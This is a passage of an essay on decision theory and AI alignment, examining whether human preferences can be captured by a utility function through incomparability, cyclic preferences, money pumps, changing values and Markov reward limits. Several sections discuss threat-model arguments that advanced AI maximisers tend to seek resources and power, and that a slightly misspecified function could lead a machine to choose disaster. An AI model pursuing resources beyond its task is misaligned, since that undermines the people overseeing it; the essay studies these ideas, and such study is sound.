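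In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) try to establish completeness from the logic of words such as "better", "taller" and "more useful". For example, if Grana Padano isn't as good as Parmesan, then Parmesan is better. This inference seems impossible to fault, but it would fail if two cheeses could be incomparable. In an earlier article, they applied the same reasoning to preference. They argued that to prefer tea to coffee is to like tea more, and that some languages can hardly express it any other way. In Irish, "I prefer tea to coffee" is roughly "tea is better with me than coffee". If "like more" obeys the same logic as "better", everybody has complete preferences, and someone whose preferences seem to have a gap has a preference she doesn't know about.

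They admit that almost everyone else would reject this conclusion. The same reasoning implies that nobody has ever had cyclic preferences, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments that found real cycles, unless those experiments measured something other than liking. Another of their arguments starts from the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Two incomparable careers must then be either both good or both not good, and the same holds for "very good" and "superb". That would be a strange coincidence for two such different careers. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) defend incomparability against arguments built on this principle.

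If the linguistic argument succeeds, it shows that English speakers cannot correctly say that two careers are incomparable, but it does not determine which career is better. Dorr and his co-authors think that many alleged cases of incomparability are really cases of vagueness. So their argument might give Shah a complete ranking but no way, even in principle, to say which action sequence ranks highest.

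Chang herself thinks two things can compare in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a row of sculptors, each slightly less gifted than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the row, including Michelangelo. Since he is not more creative than Michelangelo, less creative or equally creative, some other relation must hold between them. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is itself vague, so this argument may be no better than the sorites argument about the bald man.

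Whether parity exists matters a good deal to Chang, who thinks a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable, but it matters less to Shah. A small raise would break a tie but need not break parity, so parity is not a tie and no utility function can represent it. Chang writes that, without the assumption that there are only three relations, it is unclear how standard utility functions could model rational preferences.

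Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that human preferences are incomplete. Their example is a person choosing whether to stay in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. They hold that utility functions at best approximate human preferences, and they cite experiments as proof that the gaps in people's preferences are real. Such experiments are hard to interpret, so the argument from examples seems stronger. It succeeds if even one pair of lives near the top of the ranking can't be ranked against each other.

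### One gap, three rankings

The woman's preferences between A+, A and B determine one thing, that A+ is better than A. Three complete rankings without ties respect this:

| Complete ranking, best first | Option at the top |
|---|---|
| A+, A, B | A+ |
| A+, B, A | A+ |
| B, A+, A | B |

Allowing ties adds two more rankings, one with B tied with A and one with B tied with A+. The counting proof in the previous section shows that each of the five rankings has a utility function. But a machine that maximised a function for the first ranking would make her a lawyer, one that maximised a function for the third would make her a clarinettist, and her preferences don't favour either machine.

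The Polish mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that such gaps can always be filled, provided the strict preferences are transitive and have no cycles. The resulting complete ranking keeps all the original preferences. For a finite set, one can take two options that the person cannot compare, x and y, rank x above y, add whatever follows by transitivity, and repeat until no gaps remain. This never creates a cycle, because a cycle would require y to be above x already, and then the two would have been comparable. For infinite sets, the proof uses the axiom of choice or a consequence of it, which guarantees that a complete ranking exists without describing one.

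The theorem shows that an ordering exists, which is all Shah asked for in the weakest sense. But it provides no reason to choose one ordering over another, because wherever two options can't be compared, the method works equally well whichever we rank higher. If the woman can't compare any two of ten lives, there are 3,628,800 complete rankings of them, and each life comes first in a tenth of those rankings.

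Economists therefore distinguish a best option from a maximal one. An option is best if it is at least as good as every other. It is maximal if no other is better, which the previous section called being unbeaten. In the woman's case, A+ and B are both maximal and no option is best. Amartya Sen argued that a person may reasonably choose any maximal option and need not wait for a best one that may not exist. On a finite set, the maximal options are exactly the ones that come first in some complete ranking that respects her preferences. So even if the ranking is chosen arbitrarily, a function built from it will never lead to a life she would count as worse than another she could have had.

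Someone sympathetic to Shah could accept this and replace "the optimal outcome" in his definition with "an outcome that nothing beats". The change is harmless if the unbeaten lives differ only in detail. But if the woman plays in an orchestra in one and works in a courtroom in another, whoever fills the gaps in the ranking chooses her career for her.

### More than one utility function

One can represent the gaps in a person's preferences instead of filling them. Aumann showed in 1962 that someone who violates completeness but meets suitable versions of the other VNM axioms still has an expected-utility function of the kind described in the previous section. The function gives a higher number to whichever lottery she prefers, but it can also give different numbers to two lotteries when she has no preference between them, so nobody can identify her gaps from it.

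In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem by using a set of functions. If a person's preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that she likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Where the functions point in different directions, she has a gap. Two functions are enough for the woman's careers, here with a slightly improved musical career, B+, as well:

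| | A | A+ | B | B+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Second function | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both functions rank A+ above A and B+ above B. The first ranks both legal careers above both musical ones, and the second does the reverse, so she cannot compare either legal career with either musical one.

The set also settles some choices between lotteries that look impossible at first. The philosopher Caspar Hare (2010) described one that fits this example, in which a coin decides her career. Under the first plan, heads gives her A+ and tails gives her B+. Under the second, heads gives her B and tails gives her A. Whichever way the coin lands, she can't compare the two plans' outcomes. But both plans offer even odds of law and music, and the first adds a raise in either case. Both functions assign 3 to the first plan and 2 to the second, so the first is better. Hare agreed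 that she should take it. Others still dispute this, because she wouldn't be glad she had taken it whichever way the coin landed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations like these so that AI systems can show hard choices instead of hiding them in a single number. They mention rewards with several components, one for each value, and utilities that are intervals. In the simplest version of interval utility, one option is better than another when its whole interval lies above the other's. Suppose A's interval is 1 to 2, A+'s is 3 to 4, and B's is 1.5 to 3.5. Then A+ is better than A, and B overlaps both.

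But such intervals cannot represent the case where a raise is possible in both careers. If B+ lies wholly above B but overlaps A, and A+ lies wholly above A but overlaps B, then the top of B is at least as high as the bottom of A+, which is above the top of A. The top of A is in turn at least as high as the bottom of B+, which is above the top of B, so the top of B would have to be above itself. A set of functions can represent this case, as the table shows. With any of these formats, a machine that has to act still needs a further rule for cases where the functions or components conflict. It could ask the woman or toss a coin, but either way it isn't maximising the single function that Shah described.

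### Preferences that run in a circle

A cycle may leave no sequence unbeaten, whereas a gap leaves at least one, and Szpilrajn's theorem doesn't apply to cycles. Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) describes how a careful person might end up with cyclic preferences. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has an off setting and 1,000 others, and the difference between one setting and the next is too small to feel. Each week he can either stay where he is or receive $10,000 to move up one setting, but he can never go back down. Taking the money seems sensible every week, yet at the top setting he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly return it all to have the device off again.

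There are 1,001 action sequences, one for each setting at which he might stop. He prefers stopping at 1 to stopping at 0, stopping at 2 to stopping at 1, and so on, but he prefers stopping at 0 to stopping at 1,000, so for every sequence there is another he prefers. Quinn thought the man should pick a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, like McClennen's resolute chooser. This may be good advice, but it does not produce a ranking, because if he plans to stop at 15, he still prefers the sequence that stops at 16.

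The man may be wrong about one of the steps. If pain and money can be measured on one scale, a thousand net gains could not add up to a net loss, so at least one step must add pain that outweighs the money he gets for it. Defenders of the puzzle reply that pain is a matter of how it feels, and no step feels any different from the one before. But two settings that feel the same side by side may still differ in how they compare with a third. For example, the man might be able to tell setting 11 from zero but not setting 10 from zero. Settings 10 and 11 would then differ in feeling, and he would have missed the difference because he compared only neighbouring settings. This answer to the defenders seems right about the man's pain, but it does not show that his pain and his money share a scale, which someone who believes in incomparable values would deny.

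Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels built longer sequences without relying on differences too small to notice. Three years of pain seem worse than one year of slightly more intense agony, and nine years of slightly milder pain seem worse still. After enough steps, the pain is no worse than a mosquito bite but lasts unimaginably long. If "worse than" is transitive, this mild pain is worse than the year of agony. Temkin and Rachels find that incredible and conclude that "worse than" is not transitive.

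Most philosophers have tried to answer the argument without giving up transitivity. Dorr and his co-authors treat transitivity as part of the logic of comparatives. They quote another philosopher's example, in which John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is "glofer" than Fred. We know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. They think this pattern is far more certain than any judgement about billions of years of itching. Broome has argued that our intuitions about very large numbers deserve little trust, and one could use this to defend accepting that the bites are worse. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve (2003) pointed out that a chain of acceptable steps might never reach the bites, because the steps could shrink. If the intensity falls from 10 to 9, then to 8.5, then to 8.25, with each drop half the size of the last, it never falls below 8. This shows that one can always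 be willing to trade intensity for duration without creating a cycle, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that steps of a fixed size would also be acceptable.

Chang's *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* uses parity to block the argument that an enormous population of barely worthwhile lives is better than a smaller, flourishing one. The argument relies on a spectrum of populations, each larger than the last but with worse lives, and each seemingly better than the one before. If two neighbours in the spectrum are on a par, neither is better, and transitivity no longer leads to the repugnant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they must also stay on a par however much the larger population grows, or a still larger one would restore the chain. Chang concedes that this is implausible for most things, since a big enough raise can make one career better than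 another that was on a par with it, but she thinks it may be plausible in this kind of spectrum.

This solution is as bad for Shah's argument as the original problem, because it saves transitivity by giving up completeness. If the ranking must be both transitive and complete, then either the longer, milder pain stops being worse than the shorter, more intense one at some step, or the bites are worse than the agony. Neither is impossible to believe. A ranking of one person's possible lives might also avoid the problem, since an ordinary lifetime may be too short to contain the later steps. A ranking of possible universes, which Shah had in mind when he spoke of "the best possible universe", would not avoid it so easily.

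### Whether rational people would have no gaps

Someone could also defend the premise by conceding that real people's preferences have gaps and cycles, but arguing that these would disappear if people were rational. The usual argument is the money pump, a series of trades in which each trade is acceptable to the agent but the series leaves her with something worse than she could have kept.

Suppose the woman holds A+, an offer from a law firm with the higher salary.

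1. Someone offers her B, a place in an orchestra, in exchange. She does not prefer A+ to B, so she may accept.
2. She now holds B, and someone offers her A, the legal job without the raise. She doesn't prefer B to A either, so again she may accept.
3. She ends up with A, although she could have kept A+ and she prefers it.

Her preferences permit both trades without requiring either, and the argument is that permissible choices should not add up to a sure loss. Chang suggested a pump of this kind in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson defends it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which argues for each of the VNM axioms. His defense relies on the premise that what it is rational to do at any point depends only on what can still happen. Once the woman holds B, the law firm's offer is gone. So if someone who never had that offer could reasonably trade B for A, she can too.

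Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, denies that she has to choose this way. She can follow a policy of never taking an option that is worse than one she has turned down. Once she has given up A+, she refuses A and keeps B. She loses nothing by her own standards, because she never preferred A to B. Broome suggested something similar in 2000, when he argued that a person who chooses law over music also thereby chooses law over any worse career in music.

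Thornley proves that the policy never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she looks ahead. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy could make her act against a preference only if Y is worse than X, which rules Y out, and Z is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is then worse than X too. Since both Y and Z are worse than X, she would have chosen X if she had looked ahead, and would never have faced this choice. If she hadn't known which offers were coming, her loss would be due to her ignorance and not to the gaps in her preferences.

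Gustafsson thinks it irrational to let lost opportunities influence a choice, while Thornley's policy depends on them, which is the same disagreement that the woman with ticket 7 had with her neighbour. But following Thornley's policy requires much less of a person than McClennen's resolute choice did. The woman with ticket 7 had to gamble when she wanted the million, whereas the woman with the orchestra job has no preference between B and A and lets her history decide. It is hard to see what is wrong with that. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so a person whose preferences may have gaps can resist those as well.

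Even a successful pump would not help Shah much, because it would show only that the woman ought to have some complete ranking of A+, A and B. All of the complete rankings above are immune to the pump, including those that rank different careers highest. Her behaviour under Thornley's policy fits the third ranking, since she takes B over A+ and then keeps it. If she had declined the first trade, her behaviour would have fitted one of the first two.

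The case against cyclic preferences looks stronger. Suppose someone prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. He starts with mushroom, pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom. He has the same pizza as before and a penny less. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, asked why this should trouble him. Losing a penny is bad, but it was equivalent to a series of swaps that he considered improvements. He could conclude from the swaps that he is better off, instead of changing his preferences because of the penny.

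If you are indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, then by a chain of fair trades you are indifferent between $1 and $2, and through further trades you may become indifferent between almost anything. You could argue that it would be better to become more coherent, or equally that it would be better to become less so. Grace noted that people who discover an inconsistency don't in fact seem to regard everything as equal, and that they seem to grow more coherent with time. She wanted to know why.

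The natural answer is that people trust some comparisons more than others. Given a mushroom pizza with a penny and the same pizza without one, the man sees at once which is better, and he would sooner give up one of his preferences about toppings than that judgment. This gives him a reason of his own to break the cycle, but it doesn't tell him which preference to drop, because dropping any one of the three leaves an equally coherent ranking. If he drops his preference for mushroom over onion, onion comes out on top. If he drops onion over pineapple, pineapple does, and if he drops pineapple over mushroom, mushroom does.

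### Choosing for a person who will change

Dai objects that different experiences would make someone a different person with different values. This is a problem even if the woman's preferences are complete and transitive at every moment of her life, because the action sequence she lives through affects those preferences. After twenty years in an orchestra, she may be unable to imagine that anyone would prefer the law, and after twenty years in a law firm, she may feel the same way about music. In either case she could rank every possible life, but the two rankings would have different lives at the top. Each life could also lead her to rank the other higher, as with the man in the dispute over Yuan's post who wants to be single whenever he has a relationship.

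Shah's proposal to start from the person as she is now removes one source of variation. Gloor said he would probably have different values if he had met the writers who influenced him in a different order, but this didn't worry him, because the ranking could start from the person he had become. The two agreed that future influences are the harder problem, since even a person's considered goals may depend on which experiences and arguments she meets next. Another commenter hoped that if experience changes values in ways we can understand, an AI could learn the whole range of values a person might come to have. That would be useful to know, but different values within that range would produce different rankings.

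Shah also mentioned that some people find it arbitrary to start from the present. An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) illustrates this worry. A young Russian nobleman will inherit great estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to grow conservative with age. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. An AI that started from the present person would favor giving the land away if it took its ranking from him at twenty-five, but keeping it if it waited until he was fifty.

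The philosopher L. A. Paul examined such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). People can learn what having a child is like only by having one, and doing so may also change what they care about. Paul argued that people can't make this choice rationally by imagining how much they would enjoy the new life, but they can decide whether they want to discover what it is like and become whoever it would make them. With the unlimited data Shah assumes, the AI might remove this ignorance by simulating the childless woman as a mother. But what she cares about would still change, and the AI would have to decide whether to believe the woman before the birth or the woman after it.

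In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposed a way to take account of both. He treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, and values each option by a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose the woman today rates law 6 and music 4. If she became a lawyer she would rate her life 5, and if she became a clarinettist she would rate it 9. If her present and future selves count equally, law scores (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5 and music scores (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. If her present self gets four fifths of the weight, law scores 5.8 and music 5.

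Averages like these yield a complete ranking, so this is the closest anyone has come to giving Shah what he needs when values change. But the method requires weights, and the numbers of different selves must be on the same scale. The VNM axioms don't supply a common scale for a lawyer and the clarinettist she might have been, just as they don't supply one for two strangers. If we double the lawyer's numbers, which the axioms allow, law scores (6 + 10)/2 = 8 and wins even with equal weights. Someone has to choose the scale and the weights before there is a ranking to maximise. If the woman chooses them today, the ranking is still her present self's, and in ten years she might choose different weights.

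## How much the constructed utility function tells us

If someone settles the ranking of action sequences, including whose preferences it follows and at what age, the counting proof provides a utility function. Having one doesn't set humans apart, because a utility function can be found for any behaviour, including that of objects that have no desires.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Take any policy, however foolish. For every history h and every action a, let

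U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent collects this number at each step, so it gets 10 if it follows the policy for ten steps and less if it departs from the policy at any of them. The policy therefore maximises U. The same construction works for any agent's policy, even that of a machine that only twitches.

The proof has a small gap when an action can end the sequence early. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at the third of ten steps, which earns it 3 points. The policy also covers histories in which the robot failed to switch off, where it might require the robot to keep working. A robot that stays on at the third step misses one point but follows the policy for the remaining seven steps, so it ends up with 9. Awarding points only while every action so far has matched the policy closes the gap.

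An early draft of Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), a paper about AI systems that learn an unknown utility function, avoids the problem by scoring the whole history. A history gets 1 if every action in it is the one the agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise. After describing how very intelligent systems that maximise a reward signal would tend to behave, Dewey wrote that utility maximisers cannot have a characteristic pattern of behaviour, because every agent can be rewritten as a utility maximiser.

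A LessWrong user soon asked why others there still described their values as deviations from a utility function that humans do not have. Another replied that humans do have one, in Dewey's sense, as does anything whose behaviour a computer could reproduce. A critic called this the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. A machine built to Dewey's recipe works out what the agent would do, labels that action with a 1 and performs it, but it would do the same thing without the label. The defender answered that the machine would not be a utility maximiser without the label, and that the proof needs a utility maximiser. Both were right, since we can learn nothing about a particular agent from a proof that covers every possible one.

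In a thread under Muehlhauser's 2012 post about the brain's three systems, someone tried to find an agent that Dewey's proof does not cover. A machine chooses A when offered A or B, B when offered B or C, and C when offered C or A. No numbers for A, B and C make all these choices optimal. But if one gives separate numbers to "A when the alternative was B", "A when the alternative was C" and so on, the machine does have a utility function. The proof's defender thought it normal for utility to depend on circumstances, since someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich may want jam next. The critic worried that this treats the machine's errors as part of its values. If a trader can take the machine's money by leading it round the cycle, the function must give a high number to losing money in that way.

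A utility function that assigns only 0 or 1 to histories can still satisfy the VNM axioms. Another objection was that it can't, because utilities must fill an interval, but this confuses outcomes with lotteries. If one history has utility 1 and another has utility 0, a coin toss between them has utility 0.5, and other odds give the other values in between.

Shah later used the construction in his *Value Learning* sequence to answer a popular argument that superintelligent AI would be dangerous. According to this argument, agents that violate the axioms can be exploited, a superintelligent AI would not leave itself open to exploitation, so it would maximise expected utility, and anything that does so is dangerous. Shah replied that the AI would look like a maximiser of expected utility, but so would everything else. A robot that twitches forever and an agent that always takes the option labelled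 A each maximise some utility function, and nobody can exploit them, but neither is trying to achieve anything.

He did not think that the VNM theorem was therefore useless. Most of its axioms concern lotteries, so they have little to apply to if the world is deterministic and each outcome is a complete history. Only the requirement to order the histories remains, and one can always meet it by ranking the history that happened above all the others.

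### Fitting the function to the best behaviour

Shah's proposal about human values uses the same construction, but starts from the best policy instead of the actual one. The construction works equally well for the chess player's blunders and for perfect play, so one utility function is a better guide than the other only because it was built from a better policy.

Shah wants the ranking fixed beforehand, so a person's actual behaviour can fall short of it. The proposal therefore avoids the mistake of the sharpshooter, who cannot miss because he paints the target around the bullet hole. But turning the ranking into a utility function doesn't help anyone decide what the ranking should be. An AI that had the ranking could simply carry out the top sequence, and it would behave the same way if nobody had ever turned the ranking into numbers.

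In *Rational Preference* (1996), the philosopher James Dreier made a related complaint about the advice to maximise expected utility. He argued that people who obey the axioms already do so, while those who violate them have no expected utility to maximise. He thought decision theorists should tell people to focus on the axioms instead. By the same reasoning, anyone who wants Shah's utility function should focus on the ranking, because the function follows automatically from it and there is nothing to maximise until the ranking exists.

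### What the best sequence leaves open

Shah's wording ties the function to the ranking only at the top. Suppose a woman has three lives open to her. Life a is the best, b is the same life with one dull holiday in it, and c ends in a car crash next week. Each of these functions has its maximum at a:

| | a (best) | b (nearly as good) | c (disaster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
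| Second function | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third function | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |

A perfect maximiser would give her life a under all of them. Shah hoped that an AI that missed the target might be only very slightly suboptimal, but whether it would be depends on which function it has. If something makes a impossible, a machine with the first function chooses b, one with the second has no reason to avoid the crash, and one with the third chooses the crash. The function also matters if a is possible but the machine stops searching once it finds something within 0.01 of the maximum. With the first function it might settle for the dull holiday, and with the third it might settle for the crash.

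Requiring the function to match the whole ranking rules out the second and third. If a machine cannot have *a*, it will then choose *b*. But a machine that stops searching early is still dangerous, because the values 1, 0.99 and 0.98 also fit the ranking, and they put the crash within 0.02 of the best life. A ranking doesn't specify how far apart the options are, so it can't establish that an option is only "slightly suboptimal".

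An AI could also perfectly maximise a function that is slightly wrong. In his post about the twitching robot, Shah discussed a function that should give 1 to good histories and 0 to the rest, but accidentally gives 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs his toe. No catastrophe follows. Shah thought the danger came from functions that are wrong about something general, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. But the stubbed toe is harmless only because the history that got the wrong number was nearly as good as the right ones. If the only error is that c gets 1.01, the machine chooses the crash.

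### Gambles

The numbers 3, 2, 1 and the numbers 1, 0.99, 0 both rank a above b and b above c. Suppose the woman can have either b for certain or a coin toss between a and c, and we value the toss at the average of a and c. With the first set of numbers, the toss is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as b. With the second set, the toss is worth 0.5 and b is worth 0.99, so she should choose b. With 3, 1.5 and 1, which give the same ranking, the toss is worth 2 and b is worth 1.5, so she should choose the toss.

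Counting happens to give a, b and c the values 3, 2 and 1, so a machine that treated these as cardinal utilities would be indifferent between b, the dull holiday, and a coin toss between a and c, the fatal crash. Its choices would also depend on how finely we describe the lives, which shouldn't affect anyone's view of the risk of a crash. If we add 97 versions of a that differ only in which sock she puts on first one morning, all tied with a, then a counts 100, b counts 2 and c counts 1. The toss is now worth 50.5, far more than b. If the 97 extra lives are versions of b instead, a counts 100, b counts 99 and c counts 1, so the toss is worth far less than b.

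A defender of Shah can answer that he never proposed to average the counts. If the ranking is over policies, taking the toss is one of the ranked items, placed above or below b. But then someone has to place every gamble separately, including a toss with odds of 51 to 49 as well as the fair one. The VNM theorem is valuable because it makes this unnecessary. In a later comment on his post, Shah described the theorem as a way of writing down choices briefly. Recording a person's choices among N outcomes pair by pair takes N(N − 1)/2 entries, or 4,950 for a hundred outcomes. If her choices are transitive, a ranked list of a hundred is enough. If she obeys the VNM axioms, a hundred numbers also determine her choices among the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes.

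The utility function in Shah's construction can record comparisons that someone has already made even if they violate the independence or continuity axioms, but using it to work out new comparisons depends on those axioms.

### Limiting what the function may depend on

People who think the trivial function is too easy to construct usually try to restrict what counts as a utility function. One proposal is that it should depend only on the state of the world at each moment, not on how the world got there. The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this proposal in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), using a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if only states matter to her, but if whole histories matter, she may like travelling in a circle. Eliezer Yudkowsky,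 who had claimed that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to us, used this traveller as an example of incoherence, so Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky was not thinking of whole histories.

But the restriction to states excludes much that people want. Ngo imagines an author who hopes that at least one person will read her book in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether this happened, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and would not be content to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Ngo thinks that almost everyone cares to some extent about how things come about, such as whether they kept a promise.

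The restriction doesn't really show that the traveller is inconsistent either. She comes home older and with new memories, so she is not in the state she left. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later has also, strictly speaking, faced two different choices. We ignore such details because they seem unimportant, but an agent can care about them without violating any theorem. In a revised version, Ngo added that an agent which is indifferent between all states can do anything without being inconsistent. He concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to talk, as Shah does, about whether something looks goal-directed. He has since written that he is no longer confident his two definitions are useful, though he stands by the general argument.

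Dreier proposed a simple remedy for this difficulty, which works with people. We can ask the traveller whether the memories and the sunburn made any difference to her. If she says they did not, San Francisco before the trip and San Francisco after it count as the same outcome, and she has wasted her money. This remedy means we cannot identify incoherence from behaviour alone, but that is not a problem for Shah, who wants a standard rather than a description.

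Dai suggested a more general version of this remedy in the discussion of Ngo's post. He would treat two histories as the same outcome if no optimiser in our world is likely to distinguish between them. Consider a machine that twitches in some random pattern. Nobody cares about that pattern more than any other, so all the patterns form one outcome, and no utility function can single out the one that occurred. This rules out the trivial function. Ngo was unimpressed, because the remedy relies on facts about which goals exist, and he did not see what the coherence theorems added to those facts. Dai's idea still seems right for a person's own ranking. Her possible lives should count as different only where they differ in something she could care about. That would deal with the socks example, but it requires us to know a good deal about her values before we start ranking.

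### Simple functions and useful resources

One participant in the LessWrong disputes favoured giving more weight to simple functions. People mostly act for reasons that others can understand, so the simplest function that fits someone's behaviour is unlikely to be a list of everything she did. A commenter on Shah's post similarly argued that a machine's policy with no pattern would have to exist as a table with an entry for every history, and that this table would be larger than the physical universe.

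But a simple function can be as pointless as a complicated one. An example is the function that assigns 1 to taking the option labelled A and 0 to anything else. And although no machine could store a long table of arbitrary twitches, anyone can produce such twitches by connecting a random number generator to a motor. Simplicity is also a strange requirement for the function Shah wants, because what people care about may be very complicated, and a shorter function that left out friendship would be worse.

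A third restriction concerns resources such as money, energy and computing power. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assume that an agent could do strictly better by its own utility function if it used additional resources, and show that its best strategy will then use them. The twitching robot does not meet this condition, because more money would not make its twitches more correct. Alex Turner did not assume this. He drew reward functions at random and proved that, for agents that care enough about the distant future, the best policy tends to lead towards states from which the agent can reach more final outcomes. Reward functions that favour twitching are rare in such a draw. Turner conceded that the rewards people give to machines need not resemble random ones.

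Both results give the phrase "utility maximiser" some predictive content, since they let us expect most maximisers to want resources. They do not help identify a particular person's function, because the woman who could be a lawyer or a clarinettist would want more money in either career.

### Pressure to become coherent

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, whereas the interesting question is what is likely. Even if no behaviour is ruled out, some kinds may become much more likely when agents correct their inconsistencies.

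She also denies that an agent must be coherent if an observer can find a function that fits its behaviour. For example, two couples might each be sitting in a parked car. One couple are enjoying a chat. The other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea, so neither will let the other drive. An outside observer could say that each car maximises the utility of staying put, but the second will probably leave when the quarrel ends.

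Her other example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to get morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for giving up everything except the evenings. The program might have wanted exactly that sequence of deals. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and to save money, and it weighs those two goals differently at each deal, its own goals give it a reason to change.

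Grace expects such changes to leave an agent similar to what it was, but less conflicted. Suppose a creature has no settled view about swapping between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one. It is more likely to end up valuing a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than wanting the exact series of trades it has already made. So a real agent is unlikely to end up with the sharpshooter's function, even though that function can always be constructed. An agent that no longer works against itself also wastes less effort, so it pursues its goals more effectively.

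She is careful not to overstate this pressure. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years in which it could have acted on them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page written mainly by Grace, lists the conditions for an inconsistency to lead to reform. The agent must be able to notice the inconsistency and to change its own preferences, the likely losses must be large enough to matter, and the agent must treat them as a reason to become consistent. For most people and most inconsistencies, at least one of these conditions probably fails.

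Grace's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks coherence has no consequences. It is less useful for finding the true utility function, because an exchange rate of eleven or fourteen blue balls would remove the creature's inconsistency just as well as twelve. She acknowledges that the right way to correct incoherent preferences may not be well defined.

Other critics thought Shah had answered the wrong claim. When forum members reviewed the posts of 2018, one accepted that the VNM theorem does not show that an agent has goals, but argued that Yudkowsky had made a different claim. On this reading, he meant that an agent that pursues goals must maximise expected utility, so expected utility is the right way to model it. The reviewer conceded that even this claim is empty without further restrictions on the utility function, and wanted researchers to find the right ones. Shah stood by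 his post when he reviewed it. He said he did expect people to build goal-directed systems, but not because of a theorem.

A more recent comment on the post defends the older argument by appealing to training. If training grades an AI on outcomes, an AI that runs in circles will score poorly, so a preference for circular histories will not survive training. Someone replied that this is a sensible argument for the premise Shah had found missing, that the agent cares about outcomes. That argument has to be made separately, because no coherence theorem supplies the premise.

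### Rewards that ignore the past

Engineers who build learning agents use a very restricted kind of utility function. In reinforcement learning, an agent gets a numerical reward at each step and learns to maximise the total, usually with later rewards counting for less. The reward is normally Markov, meaning it depends on the current state and action, and sometimes on the next state, but not on anything earlier. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of such a signal.

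Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this idea on three ways of describing a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The rankings can be partial. For each kind, they proved that some tasks in some environments match no Markov reward.

The man with the peanut butter sandwich illustrates why. He eats lunch and dinner, each with peanut butter or jam, and all he cares about is variety. The two mixed days are equally good, and the two monotonous days are equally bad. Let p₁ and j₁ be the rewards for peanut butter and jam at lunch, and p₂ and j₂ the rewards at dinner, after any discounting. The days are then worth:

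| Lunch | Dinner | His ranking | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut butter | Jam | Best | p₁ + j₂ |
| Jam | Peanut butter | Best | j₁ + p₂ |
| Peanut butter | Peanut butter | Worst | p₁ + p₂ |
| Jam | Jam | Worst | j₁ + j₂ |

The two best days together are worth p₁ + p₂ + j₁ + j₂, and so are the two worst days, so no choice of rewards can make both of the best days worth more than both of the worst. Yet his ranking is complete and transitive, and counting gives it a utility function, with 4 for each mixed day and 2 for each monotonous one. In Abel and colleagues' own version, an agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal.

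Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every kind of small environment they tried, typically with four states and three actions. They drew sets of acceptable policies at random and found some that no reward could make optimal. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the less often a reward existed. A suitable reward exists more often if the acceptable policies can differ in value, as long as each beats every unacceptable one. Suppose the man minds only a day of nothing but jam. No reward can make the other three days equally good and that one worse, but a reward of 1 for peanut butter and 0 for jam gives those three days 2, 1 and 1 and the jam day 0. The researchers also found an efficient procedure that constructs a suitable reward if one exists and reports failure if not.

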